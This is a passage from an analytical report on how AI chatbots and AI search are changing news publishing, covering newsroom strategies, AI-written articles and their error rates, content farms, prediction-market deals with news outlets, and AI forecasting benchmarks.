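The answers fit part of the hypothesis. Many executives expected to cut general news and service journalism (practical guidance, such as how to renew a passport), both of which a chatbot can supply, and at least 55% planned more opinion. But almost all planned more investigations, as the rival hypothesis predicts. Contextual analysis could support either hypothesis, because an article explaining a court ruling may contain only checkable facts or consist mostly of the writer's judgement.

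Each balance counts executives without measuring how much they plan to change. An editor who commissions one more investigation a year and doubles the number of columns would answer "more" to both questions, though most of the added articles would be columns. Investigations are also easy to promise, but a newsroom that has lost half its search visits may never be able to afford them.

### Large sites before AI Overviews

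In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, Zhao and Berman (2026) measured what publishers did instead of asking them. They studied 30 large news sites, mostly between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and May 2024, when Google introduced AI Overviews. The sites include CNN and the New York Times, but also the sports network ESPN and the games site IGN.

The most common response, at 24 of the 30 sites, was to add the names of AI companies' crawlers (programs that collect web pages) to a file that publishers use to ask automated visitors to stay away. Zhao and Berman compared visits to sites that had just done this with visits over the same weeks to sites that had not yet done it or never did. In the first six weeks after blocking, visits fell by about 7% on each of three traffic measures, including one that tracks real households' browsing.

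This result is fragile. Only one of the three estimates is clearly different from zero, and the fall is no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks. When Zhao and Berman extended the analysis to 500 news sites, they found a significant effect only among the top 50. They attribute the fall to chatbots mentioning the blocked publishers less often, so that fewer people thought of visiting them. But a block seems unlikely to have had this effect so quickly in 2023, when chatbots answered mostly from text collected many months earlier, which a new block could not remove.

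The study also found no sign that publishers were using AI to produce more text. It counted the components in the code of each site's pages and compared the trend with that of the 100 largest retail sites. Article and section components fell by 31% relative to the retailers, though the evidence is borderline. Interactive components such as buttons and forms rose by 68%, and advertising and tracking components by 50%. Images and video did not clearly grow faster than on retail sites.

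Zhao and Berman interpret this as a move toward formats that a language model can't easily reproduce. But a button can be part of an interactive map of election results, a sign-up form or a cookie notice. The counts are equally consistent with publishers trying to earn more from each visitor.

Publishers advertised fewer jobs of all kinds, but vacancies for writers, editors and similar staff fell more slowly, so their share of the total rose. Judging by these advertisements, newsrooms were not replacing writers with software faster than they were cutting other staff. But vacancy counts leave out dismissals, so a publisher that dismisses 90 reporters and advertises for five adds five to the count.

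None of these measures separates reporting from opinion. A newspaper that replaced its court reporter with a columnist would publish the same number of pages and advertise the same editorial job. The main study period also ended before publishers came under most of the pressure, because search traffic held steady until May 2024.

### Fewer stories at The Times, more automation at McClatchy

Newspaper companies have since gone in opposite directions. *Times ‘fewer, better stories’ strategy leads to run of audience growth* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that The Times of London has cut its output from more than 200 stories a day to about 150. Anna Sbuttoni, the newspaper's deputy head of digital, said it kept the same number of staff and then had three record months for audience in a row.

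The change began about two years earlier, when the paper checked the readership of its news stories. A quarter of them had fewer than 2,000 readers each, and many of those reported a single new fact available elsewhere. If the paper published 200 stories a day, the 50 in that quarter had fewer than 100,000 readings in total. If each took two hours to write, dropping them would free 100 hours a day, enough for a 200-hour investigation every two days. The Times put exclusive, original reporting first among its new priorities and told reporters they no longer had to file every minor development.

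This is the clearest case of a publisher leaving commodity information for original reporting, but AI may have had little to do with it. Sbuttoni did not give AI as the reason, and stories with 2,000 readers were already a poor use of a reporter's time before ChatGPT existed. The paper's audience may also have grown partly because it moved to a new web address in 2024 and did a lot of technical work to rank better in search.

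The Times launched a personal finance section in 2025, and Sbuttoni said that only UK news persuades more people to subscribe. Personal finance is service journalism, which the executives in the Reuters Institute survey most wanted to cut. The Times also puts its reporters' names and faces on social media. A video in which its chief reporter, Fiona Hamilton, explained a case that police were accused of botching drew over a million views and brought in subscribers, which suggests that readers will follow a person for her reporting as well as for her opinions.

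Other British publishers have made similar cuts. Tobitt (2026) reports in *Hearst starts with ‘why’ as journalists asked to produce fewer articles* that Hearst UK now asks journalists to explain why they are producing each piece, and that the Telegraph has reduced its newsletters from about 40 to 26. Tobitt links the wider move from quantity to quality to falling traffic from Google.

McClatchy, which owns 29 daily newspapers in 14 US states, including the Miami Herald, began by giving its staff an AI tool that turns a reporter's story into additional versions. The company's instructions require a person to review each version before publication, according to TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’*. Reporters objected to having their names on these versions. How papers credited them depended on union contracts, according to TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI*. The Herald,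 whose contract gives reporters control over their bylines, credited the AI version as "based on original work by" the reporter, while a paper without a union wrote "reporting by".

McClatchy was in effect copying its own facts before anyone else could. What's New in Publishing's *How AI Is Being Used to Paper Over a Local News Crisis* quotes the journalist Mark Keierleber, who thought the AI stories seemed to bring easy clicks but perhaps not the loyalty a newspaper needs. McClatchy replied that it had 35 more reporter positions than a year earlier.

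McClatchy laid off more than 90 journalists in September 2026. A person close to the decision told the New York Times that the layoffs were not about AI, though Ariane Lange, an investigative reporter at the Sacramento Bee, said in Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy’s post-layoff future* that AI was "clearly part of the plan moving forward". Two months later, executives told staff that local journalism was no longer a viable business. *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (Keierleber, 2026) reports that paid digital subscribers had fallen by 17% in a year and visitors by 39%.

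Under a plan called Project Catalyst, McClatchy will use AI agents throughout the company and has launched four websites that carry AI-generated articles and sponsored content. The sites cover true crime, the coastal South, outdoor holidays and college sport. McClatchy powers all four through a subsidiary that uses AI to spot consumer trends and also sells goods such as a $249 cap for regrowing hair.

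McClatchy's losses do not prove that AI stories drive subscribers away. The company has heavy debts, and the hedge fund that has owned it since 2020 has cut costs aggressively. Readers may have left because there was less reporting to read. Visits to the ten biggest US news sites also fell by about a third over two years, although those sites made very different choices about AI.

Under its new plan, McClatchy is moving toward entertainment and shopping, where much of the content is neither news nor opinion. This fits neither the hypothesis nor the rival prediction of more exclusive reporting. A publisher that stops producing commodity news can therefore leave news altogether, and readers in its towns then lose facts without gaining commentary.

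Toff (2026), in *Artisanal, organic, all-natural news*, expects more newsrooms to produce AI content on an industrial scale in 2027, and more to advertise the human work behind their reporting. He doubts whether enough people will pay for news sold on its human work.

### What newspapers use AI to write

The best-known early trial was at CNET, a US technology site that began publishing articles drafted by AI in November 2022. It published 77 of them, mostly explainers about personal finance. After the site Futurism exposed the practice in January 2023, CNET reviewed the articles and corrected 41. One had told readers that $10,000 saved at 3% interest would earn $10,300 in the first year, when it would earn $300. Explainers like these have since lost more readers to AI Overviews than any other kind of page.

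AI text has since become common in newspapers. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) used Pangram, software that estimates whether AI wrote a text, to check 186,507 articles that 1,528 US newspapers published online between June and September 2025. It labelled 5.2% as AI-generated and another 4% as a mixture of human and AI writing, about 9% in all. The share is probably higher now, since the models have improved and more newsrooms use them.

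Small papers used AI more than large ones. Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. It flagged 8% of articles in English and 31% of those in other languages, mostly Spanish. Part of that gap may come from newsrooms using AI to translate.

The software's average score was highest for weather (27.7%), followed by science and technology (16.1%) and health (11.7%), and much lower for crime (5.2%) and war (4.3%). At Advance Publications, which owns several large regional sites, 81% of weather articles contained AI text. A weather report is mostly prediction, but reporters get the forecast from meteorologists, so AI is restating a public forecast rather than making one.

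Newspapers therefore seem to use AI mainly for subjects where the facts are already public and a mistake is unlikely to bring a lawsuit. Reporters also use it to write up their own work. Russell and colleagues followed ten experienced reporters who had each published several flagged articles, on subjects such as local government and public safety. AI text appeared in none of their articles before ChatGPT, and in about 40% in 2025. The researchers chose these reporters because they used AI heavily, so the figures do not describe reporters in general.

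Some of the paper's authors work for Pangram Labs, which makes the detector, but the evidence that it seldom mistakes human writing for AI is fairly strong. It flagged only five of 5,029 opinion pieces that three national newspapers published before December 2022, when almost nobody was using AI to write. At that rate it would wrongly flag about 190 of the 186,507 recent articles, but it flagged about 17,000. It may do worse on local papers, whose style differs from that of national ones. GPTZero, a rival detector, agreed with Pangram on 490 of 500 articles that Pangram had labeled human-written, but on only 392 of 500 that Pangram had labeled AI-generated.

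The label "mixed" is a bigger problem because it covers both a reporter who asked a chatbot to tidy two paragraphs and one who let it draft most of the story. Quotations can also mislead. Russell and colleagues describe a story that the software judged to be human writing, even though it quoted a press statement that a source seems to have written with AI.

### Errors in AI-written news

Russell and colleagues also checked 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human for claims that were false or had no basis in the source material. They found at least one such claim in 41% of the AI articles and 5% of the human ones. Typical errors were invented quotations, wrong statistics and misdated events.

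The gap is too large to be due to chance, but AI may not be the only cause. The AI articles came disproportionately from small papers, which have fewer editors to catch mistakes. The check used only 200 articles, so the true rates could be several percentage points higher or lower.

If the rates hold across the full collection, about 4,000 AI-written articles and about 8,500 human-written ones would contain a false claim. AI wrote 5.2% of the articles but would account for about a third of those with false claims. These estimates leave out mixed articles, which the researchers did not check.

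These fabrications differ from the speculation in the hypothesis because no publisher chose them to attract readers. A fabricated quotation in a school board story probably brings the paper no extra visits. It appears because AI made writing almost free, while checking still takes an editor's time. Publishers that move from reporting to cheap restatement can therefore add untrue claims to the news even if they publish no opinion.

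Readers can seldom tell which articles to be careful with. Of 200 articles flagged for AI use, each from a different newspaper, seven disclosed using AI, and 186 of the newspapers had no public policy on it. A newspaper that checks its AI drafts carefully therefore looks much the same to readers as one that doesn't, which makes it harder to recover the cost of checking by building a reputation for accuracy.

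### Who uses AI to write opinion

National newspapers used AI more for opinion than for news. At the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, Pangram flagged 4.56% of opinion pieces between June and September 2025, but only 0.71% of news articles, a ratio of 6.4 to one. The gap was widest at the Post and narrowest at the New York Times:

| Newspaper | Opinion pieces flagged | News articles flagged |
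|---|---|---|
| Washington Post | 5.51% | 0.55% |
| Wall Street Journal | 4.99% | 0.74% |
| New York Times | 2.94% | 1.80% |

These rates imply only about 156 opinion pieces and 72 news articles over three months. But the share of opinion pieces flagged for AI use rose quickly, from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in the first nine months of 2025. In about 86% of the flagged opinion pieces, a person had written at least part of the text.

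Most of the writers were occasional contributors. Politicians, executives and scientists used AI the most. Veteran columnists hardly used it, with fewer than 0.5% of their pieces flagged. Russell and colleagues suggest that occasional contributors lack the editorial routines and newsroom support that columnists have.

The difference also makes economic sense. People read a senator's article because a senator signed it, and many politicians and executives had assistants who drafted such articles long before AI. A chatbot probably does some of that drafting now. A columnist's readers pay for her particular way of writing and thinking, which they would lose if a chatbot wrote her columns. She might still use AI for research, which a text detector cannot identify.

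Guest contributors' use of AI suggests that the writing in an opinion piece is no longer scarce. The newspaper still controls who appears on its pages, and a famous contributor's name still has value. Neither helps a small local paper that fills its opinion page with unsolicited articles.

Russell and colleagues measured how people wrote opinion pieces in these newspapers, not whether editors published more of them, so their figures do not show that AI has increased the amount of opinion. Easier drafting probably brings in more submissions for about the same number of places, so editors have more to read and reject. Websites with no editor don't have this limit on how much they publish.

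### Content farms

Content farms, which publish cheap articles in bulk to earn advertising revenue, existed long before ChatGPT, but people had to write the articles. In April 2023, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, identified 49 sites that seemed to be written mostly or entirely by AI, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The rise of AI generated news websites*. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* (Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2026) counted 3,006 such sites in 16 languages as of 17 March 2026.

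NewsGuard counts a site only if AI produces a substantial part of its content with little human supervision, an average reader could mistake that content for the work of journalists, and the site does not clearly disclose its use of AI. This excludes openly automated sites such as RuntimeWire. Counts that use other criteria can be much larger. Jordaan (2026), in *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reports more than 15,000 fake AI news sites in French alone.

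The total more than doubled in the year to March 2026, when NewsGuard said it was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. At that pace it would reach roughly 5,600 to 7,300 by early December. Some of the apparent acceleration may come from better detection, since NewsGuard had just begun using Pangram's software to find candidates for its analysts to review. NewsGuard also sells its data to advertisers and AI companies, which gives it a reason to stress the problem.

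Most farms earn money from programmatic advertising, in which software places ads on sites without much regard to their quality. At NewsEngine's advertised costs, a farm could publish about 9,000 articles a month for under $40. If advertisers pay $10 per 1,000 visits, the farm covers that cost with 4,000 visits, or less than one for every two articles. At $1 per 1,000 visits, it needs four or five visits per article.

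Content farms publish rewritten news, rumours and made-up stories, but the counts don't measure how much of each. MediaPost's *AI generated news sites more than double* reports that the new sites were producing dozens and sometimes hundreds of clickbait articles in 2023, including some false claims such as celebrity death hoaxes. Sadeghi and colleagues write that farms are often the first to publish false claims about brands, public health, politicians and celebrities. NewsGuard's analysts look for false claims, so they may notice them more than the thousands of dull rewrites.

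Some content farms invent facts, although in Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model they would have no reason to, because a rewritten fact costs a farm no more than an invented one and also attracts careful readers.

One likely reason is that rival producers in the model never copy one another. If 300 sites rewrite the same company announcement and split 30,000 visits evenly, each earns $1 at $10 per 1,000 visits. A hoax that only one site has earns $20 if it draws 2,000 visits before anyone copies or disproves it. Original reporting also gives a newspaper a story its rivals don't have, but the newspaper has to pay to find the facts.

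Newspapers have the same opportunity but mostly don't take it, because they could lose subscribers or a libel case over a hoax. A content farm with a generic name has no subscribers to lose, and its owner can reopen under another name. Advertisers have more power over it because they can refuse to appear on untrustworthy sites, but Sadeghi and colleagues say brands have to take steps to exclude such sites.

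The number of content farms is a poor measure of their effect on the public, because thousands of sites could have fewer readers between them than one large newspaper. Answer engines could help such sites reach more people by using them as sources. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that sites of unknown origin posed as local news outlets before the November 2026 US elections and promoted candidates in important House races. ChatGPT's answers drew on these sites, while Google's products avoided promoting them. Whoever paid for the sites may have wanted votes rather than advertising revenue, and so could have run them at a loss. AI makes such sites cheaper to run, whether or not it wrote these articles.

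AI has therefore made opinion and conjecture cheaper to produce, along with facts, and a site can even invent the columnist. Russell and colleagues found one outlet, Argonaut, that published only AI-generated articles under the names of reporters who did not seem to exist. Readers have no reason to seek out a name they have never heard of, so an invented columnist's articles will usually earn no more than any other page on the site.

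## Are prediction markets part of the shift?

A prediction market is an exchange for contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Unlike columnists, its traders lose money when their forecasts are wrong. The two largest prediction markets are Kalshi and Polymarket, and since late 2025 both have signed deals that put their odds on television news and news websites. News outlets that show these odds are moving toward prediction, which fits the hypothesis, though AI may have little to do with it.

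### Reading a price as a probability

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a company wins its appeal and nothing if it loses, and the contract trades at 62 cents. A trader who thinks the company has a 70% chance expects to get back 70 cents on average, so she buys, which pushes the price up. A trader who thinks the chance is 50% can bet against the company for 38 cents and expect 50 cents back, which pushes the price down. The price settles where these bets balance, so 62 cents implies roughly a 62% chance.

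Trading fees make a contract's price a less precise estimate of an event's probability. If a contract is priced at 62 cents and each trade has a 2-cent fee, buying is profitable on average only if the true chance is above 64%, and betting against is profitable only if it is below 60%. Nobody profits on average by correcting the price if the true chance is between 60% and 64%. The problem is worse for long shots. Betting against an impossible event priced at 2 cents costs 98 cents plus the fee and returns $1, so the price can continue to imply a 2% chance.

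Many markets also have too few traders to correct a mistake. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (August 2026) examined 7,466 markets on US congressional races and found that 87% held less than $10,000. A supporter could therefore lift a candidate's odds with a modest bet. Kalshi argues that other traders cancel out such attempts, and they do have a reason to. If a candidate's true chance is 40% and a supporter has pushed the price to 60 cents, anyone who bets against the candidate gains 20 cents a contract on average. But a journalist may quote the 60% before anyone notices the error and bets against it.

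Traders may also pay more for a contract than their forecast justifies. A company that would suffer under a new tariff might buy contracts on the tariff as insurance. Molly White, who researches the cryptocurrency industry, told The New Republic that Polymarket's odds can reflect what cryptocurrency enthusiasts want to happen (*The Media’s Embrace of Prediction Markets Could Be a Devil’s Bargain*).

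### The deals with news organisations

The table draws on The New Republic, Axios' *CNN strikes prediction data partnership with Kalshi*, CJR's *The Problem with Binding News and Prediction Markets* (2026), Grigera Naón's *Prediction markets’ reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin* (2026), and an announcement on Kalshi's site.

| News organisation | Partner | What the deal covers | What is known of the money |
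|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Kalshi | An on-air ticker and live data, which chief data analyst Harry Enten uses in his reports | CNN pays nothing for the data and has agreed to use no other prediction market's |
| CNBC | Kalshi | A ticker beside some on-air segments, and a CNBC page on Kalshi's site with markets that CNBC selects | CNBC owns a small stake in Kalshi and mentions it in related stories |
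| Fox News | Kalshi | Few details, but Fox says it will not rely on Kalshi for election coverage | Undisclosed |
| Dow Jones | Polymarket | Planned use of the odds across The Wall Street Journal, Barron's and MarketWatch | Undisclosed |
| Substack | Polymarket | Live odds for the platform's writers to use | Undisclosed |
| Associated Press | Kalshi | The AP's vote counts and race calls, for display on Kalshi | Kalshi is the AP's customer, at an undisclosed price |

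In most cases, it is unclear who pays whom. Axios describes the deals as a way for newsrooms to earn licensing revenue, but also implies that newsrooms other than CNN pay for the data.

Odds are commodity information about the future, so they do little to make a publisher distinctive. CNN's agreement stops it from using Polymarket but does not stop CNBC and Fox from using Kalshi, and anyone can look up the same price on Kalshi's site.

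In the AP's deal, by contrast, the news agency supplies facts to the market. Somebody has to establish who won an election before traders can be paid, and Kalshi's users want to follow the count. Betting on events may therefore add a little to the demand for reporting.

The platforms have a legal reason to want these partnerships. More than 20 federal lawsuits accuse them of running illegal gambling businesses, and they would rather be regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, than by each state's gambling authority. CJR suggests that contracts on politics and economics help them look like financial exchanges, and that news organisations supply subjects for these contracts and lend the platforms credibility.

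### Mostly sport

*Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026) reports that monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from $1.9 billion in May 2025 to $26 billion in May 2026 and $53 billion in July, largely because of sport. *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (Basis Desk, 2026) cites the investment firm a16z crypto’s figure of $123.6 billion for October across all prediction markets, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. That figure is notional volume, which normally counts every contract at its full $1 payout. A contract bought for 5 cents adds a dollar to the total, so people risked much less than $123.6 billion.

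The clearest figure for sport's share of prediction-market trading comes from the trading app Robinhood. *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) reports that contracts on other subjects made up about 30% of this trading on the app in the third quarter of 2026, which leaves about 70% for sport. Three months earlier, sport made up about 85%. Robinhood handled only $16.4 billion of trading that quarter, compared with about $142 billion at Kalshi. Nearly half of Kalshi's total came from parlays, single bets that pay only if several outcomes all happen.

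Elections are a small part of prediction-market trading. Traders exchanged $2.7 billion on the 2026 midterms, according to *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026). That is about 5% of what they traded on all subjects in July alone, and less than the $3.1 billion they have already traded on the 2028 presidential race.

### What odds could add to the news

The best argument for putting odds in the news is that they can be checked against what happens. A pundit who writes that an appeal "could well fail" can claim to have been right whatever the outcome, but a price of 62 cents is a definite forecast, and anyone can see whether contracts at that price pay out about 62% of the time.

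Unlike newspapers, prediction markets also offer a way to profit from disproving a rumour. Someone who has checked the rumour may be able to bet against it and push the odds toward the truth. But the profit goes to the trader, who may have learned the truth from a newspaper.

Prediction markets can be accurate even if few traders are well informed. The New Republic describes research from London Business School and Yale that attributes the markets' accuracy to fewer than 4% of accounts. In *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026), the Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that 1% of wallets accounted for 68% of midterm betting on Polymarket. Those wallets might belong to the best forecasters or to rich partisans, and we can't tell which from the figure alone.

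Journalists can use prediction market odds without building a story around them. In *Is the blue wave forecast by polling real?*, Yglesias (2026) found the odds useful for checking whether polls were overstating the Democrats' lead and for gauging the conventional wisdom, but he thought they added little to the polls.

### What could go wrong

The people who know most about an event may not be allowed to trade on it. US authorities charged a soldier with using classified information to make more than $400,000 on Polymarket by betting on the operation to capture Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to Axios' *Kalshi launches an "S&P 500 for politics"* (2026). Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has suggested that insider trading could benefit the public by revealing information sooner. But in the soldier's case, a jump in the odds could have warned Maduro. Polymarket and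 Kalshi both announced new bans on insider trading in March 2026, after two senators introduced a bill to keep sports contracts off federally regulated exchanges.

CJR goes further, arguing that markets can offer real insight only if some participants have non-public information. That overstates the problem, because a trader can also do well by analysing public polls better than others.

Some contracts also pay out according to what news organisations report, which gives a trader with money at stake a reason to press a reporter to change a sentence. The New Republic raises the related worry that viewers will suspect a reporter of betting on an outcome and slanting the coverage to match. Even if unfounded, that suspicion could make people trust a newsroom less and be less willing to subscribe.

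The most concrete harm so far came from people treating odds as results. In June 2026 the markets gave Spencer Pratt, a Republican and former reality-television star, about a 75% chance of advancing from the Los Angeles mayoral primary, but he finished third. The Straits Times' *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation* (2026) reports that right-wing influencers cited the odds as evidence of fraud, and that some posts containing misinformation were marked as paid partnerships. Kalshi later told its paid partners not to question official vote counts and threatened to drop those who alleged rigging without evidence.

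A 75% forecast should fail one time in four, so Pratt's defeat was weak evidence that the odds were wrong and no evidence that the vote count was wrong. Showing the odds on a ticker doesn't teach viewers this.

### How the markets did in the midterms

Critics of the markets had collected several failures before November. Both platforms gave Francesca Hong about a 95% chance of winning the Democratic primary for governor of Wisconsin, and she lost by less than half a percentage point. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal on further surprises in Brazil and Serbia. One of Kalshi's founders answered the Wisconsin critics with "5% is not 0%", which is true, but the same defence could be made of any forecast short of certainty. Picking out failures is no better as a test, because people remember the favourites who lost, and a fair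 test has to score every forecast.

Forecasters use the Brier score for this. For a single forecast it is

(*p* − *y*)²

where *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave to the event, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 62% scores 0.14 if the event happens and 0.38 if it doesn't. The average over many events measures accuracy. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

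The Democrats won the House of Representatives easily on 3 November and also won the Senate. The table compares Polymarket's final forecasts with those of two rivals. The first is Silver Bulletin, the statistician Nate Silver's forecasting site, whose model relies heavily on polls. The second is a group of "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, whose predictions are sold by the company Good Judgment.

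| Final forecasts | Polymarket's Brier score | Rival's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Who would control the House | 0.003 | 0.0016 (Silver Bulletin) |
| Who would control the Senate | 0.056 | 0.032 (Silver Bulletin) |
| 16 Senate races | 0.101 | 0.086 (superforecasters) |
| 415 House races | 0.025 | 0.029 (Silver Bulletin) |

The first two rows come from Morris (2026), *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*. We can learn little from them because each covers one event, so the best score goes to whichever forecast was most confident in the Democrats. Morris also runs the polling site FiftyPlusOne and was grading its model, which did better than Silver's on the House and slightly worse on the Senate. Kalshi's scores were close to Polymarket's.

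The Senate comparison also comes from an interested party, Good Judgment, in *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). It assumes that the Democrat won in Alaska, where counting was unfinished, but the superforecasters' lead would be larger if she lost. About two-fifths of the lead comes from Iowa, the only race where superforecasters and Polymarket favoured different candidates. Superforecasters gave the Democrat a 52% chance and Polymarket gave him 43%. Superforecasters were also more optimistic than Polymarket about the Democrats who won in Ohio, Michigan, Kansas and South Carolina. All five successes, including Iowa, may come from one correct judgement that the national swing would be large.

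The House comparison, *Polymarket vs FLIPR House predictions* (2026), is by the mathematics blog Mark's Math, which seems to have no stake in the result. Polymarket did better, but the difference is only about 1.5 times its standard error, so luck could explain it. The two forecasts were almost identical in 289 of the 415 districts.

Timing also affects how prediction markets compare with polls and forecasts. A New York Times analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), found the markets no better than poll-based forecasts for most of the campaign, but better close to the election, when the polls had gone stale. Morris (2026), in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, adds that the markets' late advantage applied to individual races. Williams (2026), in *Prediction markets vs. polls*, wrote for a Fox television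 station that the markets had largely outperformed late polls in several key races. This fits the pattern, though Fox has a deal with Kalshi, and a raw poll is easier to beat than a model that combines hundreds of polls.

On most measures, the odds were about as good as the best free forecasts. Boniello (2026), in *Nate Silver Brawls With Kalshi CEO Over Who Deserves Credit*, reports that Silver publicly objected when Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, promoted the industry's part in forecasting the result. Silver has a point about credit, because traders could read his model and every published poll before they bet, whereas pollsters had to pay to find out how people meant to vote. The markets may have added information in the last few days, but for most of the campaign their prices largely reflected facts that others had gathered.

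### Did AI's cheap facts cause the boom?

The timing gives little support to the idea that AI drove the growth of prediction markets. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and Google's AI Overviews in May 2024, yet a year later monthly trading was still only $1.9 billion. It then rose more than 13-fold in a year, mostly through sport, where facts such as football scores were free long before chatbots.

Changes in regulation fit the dates better. The CFTC kept Polymarket out of the United States from 2022 until late 2025, and the second Trump administration eased the restrictions. Donald Trump Jr. is an investor in Polymarket and a paid adviser to Kalshi. The CFTC's chair, Michael Selig, wants to apply the "minimum effective dose of regulation". Federal oversight is especially valuable to the platforms for sports contracts, because it could let them offer these in states that outlaw gambling, such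 as Utah and Hawaii.

Betting revenue explains why so many companies have joined in. Robinhood earned $173 million from event contracts in the third quarter, more than six times as much as a year earlier. The platforms have also spent heavily on marketing, including paid posts by influencers. Gouker (2026), in *Making Sports Event Contracts 21+ Feels Like A No-Brainer?*, describes preliminary findings in which New York City Council investigators accused the platforms of deceptive marketing to create "buzz" among young users. The investigators also found that individual accounts had disproportionate losses compared with institutional ones.

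AI could still have contributed to publishers' decisions to sign these deals. Danny Funt, who wrote a book about American sports gambling, compared them with earlier deals between sports-betting companies and news organisations, such as ESPN's with DraftKings, which some people saw as a "necessary evil" for businesses struggling to survive. AI answers have made survival harder. CNN, for example, has lost most of its search visits. But nobody outside the companies knows whether CNN earns anything from Kalshi, and showing odds on a ticker takes no reporters, so the odds have not visibly taken money from newsgathering. Publishers might have signed the same deals under less pressure, since television channels signed similar ones with betting companies before AI search existed.

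Demand for predictions is even older, as cable channels' success with pundits showed. Prediction markets have benefited from that demand, which did not depend on facts becoming easy to get.

### Is prediction becoming a commodity too?

If an AI system can forecast as well as an expert, publishers will find it as hard to charge for predictions as for football scores. AI forecasting has improved quickly enough to make this a serious possibility.

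Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs tournaments in which AI bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions without seeing each other's answers. In the second quarter of 2025, the combined forecasts of the best bots scored 20 points below those of a team of professionals, on a scale where zero means equal accuracy. Between January and April 2026, the gap was 1.25 points, small enough to be due to chance. The humans were more accurate on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but when the bots were more accurate, their margins tended to be larger. Individually, nine of the ten professionals scored higher than every bot. Some of those bots used models such as GPT-5.1, and AI companies have released much stronger ones since.

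A second comparison comes from ForecastBench, a continuing test that includes questions from prediction markets. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above superforecasters on market questions, which often concern one-off events that call for judgement. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* made a similar case earlier that month, and noted that systems built for forecasting do better than off-the-shelf chatbots.

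Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions once, in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The institute has to estimate how the humans would have done on later questions, and it concedes that the estimate gets less reliable with time. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment has a commercial interest in making it. A new round of superforecaster predictions would answer it better than further argument.

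Beating the market is harder than matching the experts. ForecastBench shows each participant the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated how well a participant would score by simply repeating that price, on an index where perfect forecasts score 100 and a constant answer of 50% scores 50:

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
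|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better once Dominus adjusted for the number of entries tested, since a few out of 527 will look good by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Dominus thinks it fair to judge them without that adjustment because other people had already singled them out, and on that basis both beat the market. Many of the 442 are older or simpler systems, so their results are a poor guide to the best AI now available.

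These results suggest that an average AI forecast adds nothing to a prediction market's price, which anyone can see for free, while the best ones may add a little. Readers can therefore get a competent prediction about a major event for almost nothing. A newspaper that turned to routine forecasting because the price of facts was falling would soon find the price of forecasts falling too, although readers might still follow a forecaster they trust.

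Local and obscure questions could be different, because people rarely study markets with less than $10,000 in them, while a bot can research thousands at a few cents each and bet against the least plausible prices. These bets would make the odds in small races more sensible, but they would not reveal how voters in a district feel if nobody has polled them. The winning bot in the Metaculus tournament also relies on existing reporting, since it begins each forecast by searching the news.

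The forecasting site FiftyPlusOne says it makes most of its income by selling finance firms, campaigns and other clients direct access to its polling averages and forecasts, and that this income pays for its free articles.

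## What does this do to what the public knows?

Epistemic health means how well an information system keeps people informed, helps them tell good sources from bad, and supplies new facts. Researchers can measure how accurate people's reading is, how well they can judge it, how many facts they hold in common, and how many new facts are being found. AI can improve one of these while damaging another. A chatbot that correctly explains a court ruling to a million people leaves them better informed but adds no new facts.

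### How many people get news from chatbots

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of the people it surveyed worldwide use a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% call chatbots their main source. Most of the growth came from Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe, and Press Gazette notes that use is not rising in the UK and US. These figures understate how many people read AI-written answers, because Google shows AI overviews to people who didn't ask for them.

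The people who get news from chatbots are mostly those who already follow the news. Among the keenest news readers, 18% use chatbots for news each week, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day. Users are also more likely to trust news from chatbots, with 44% saying they do, compared with 20% of everyone surveyed.

The most common use of chatbots for news is to ask a follow-up question (42% of users). About a third use chatbots to get the latest news, to summarise it or to assess whether a source is reliable. Many people are therefore asking AI to judge sources as well as report the news.

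Four percent of respondents say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search. Only 9% of respondents use chatbots for news, so roughly four in ten of those users say they click through regularly. People probably overstate this, since measured click rates from AI answers are much lower.

### How accurate are the answers?

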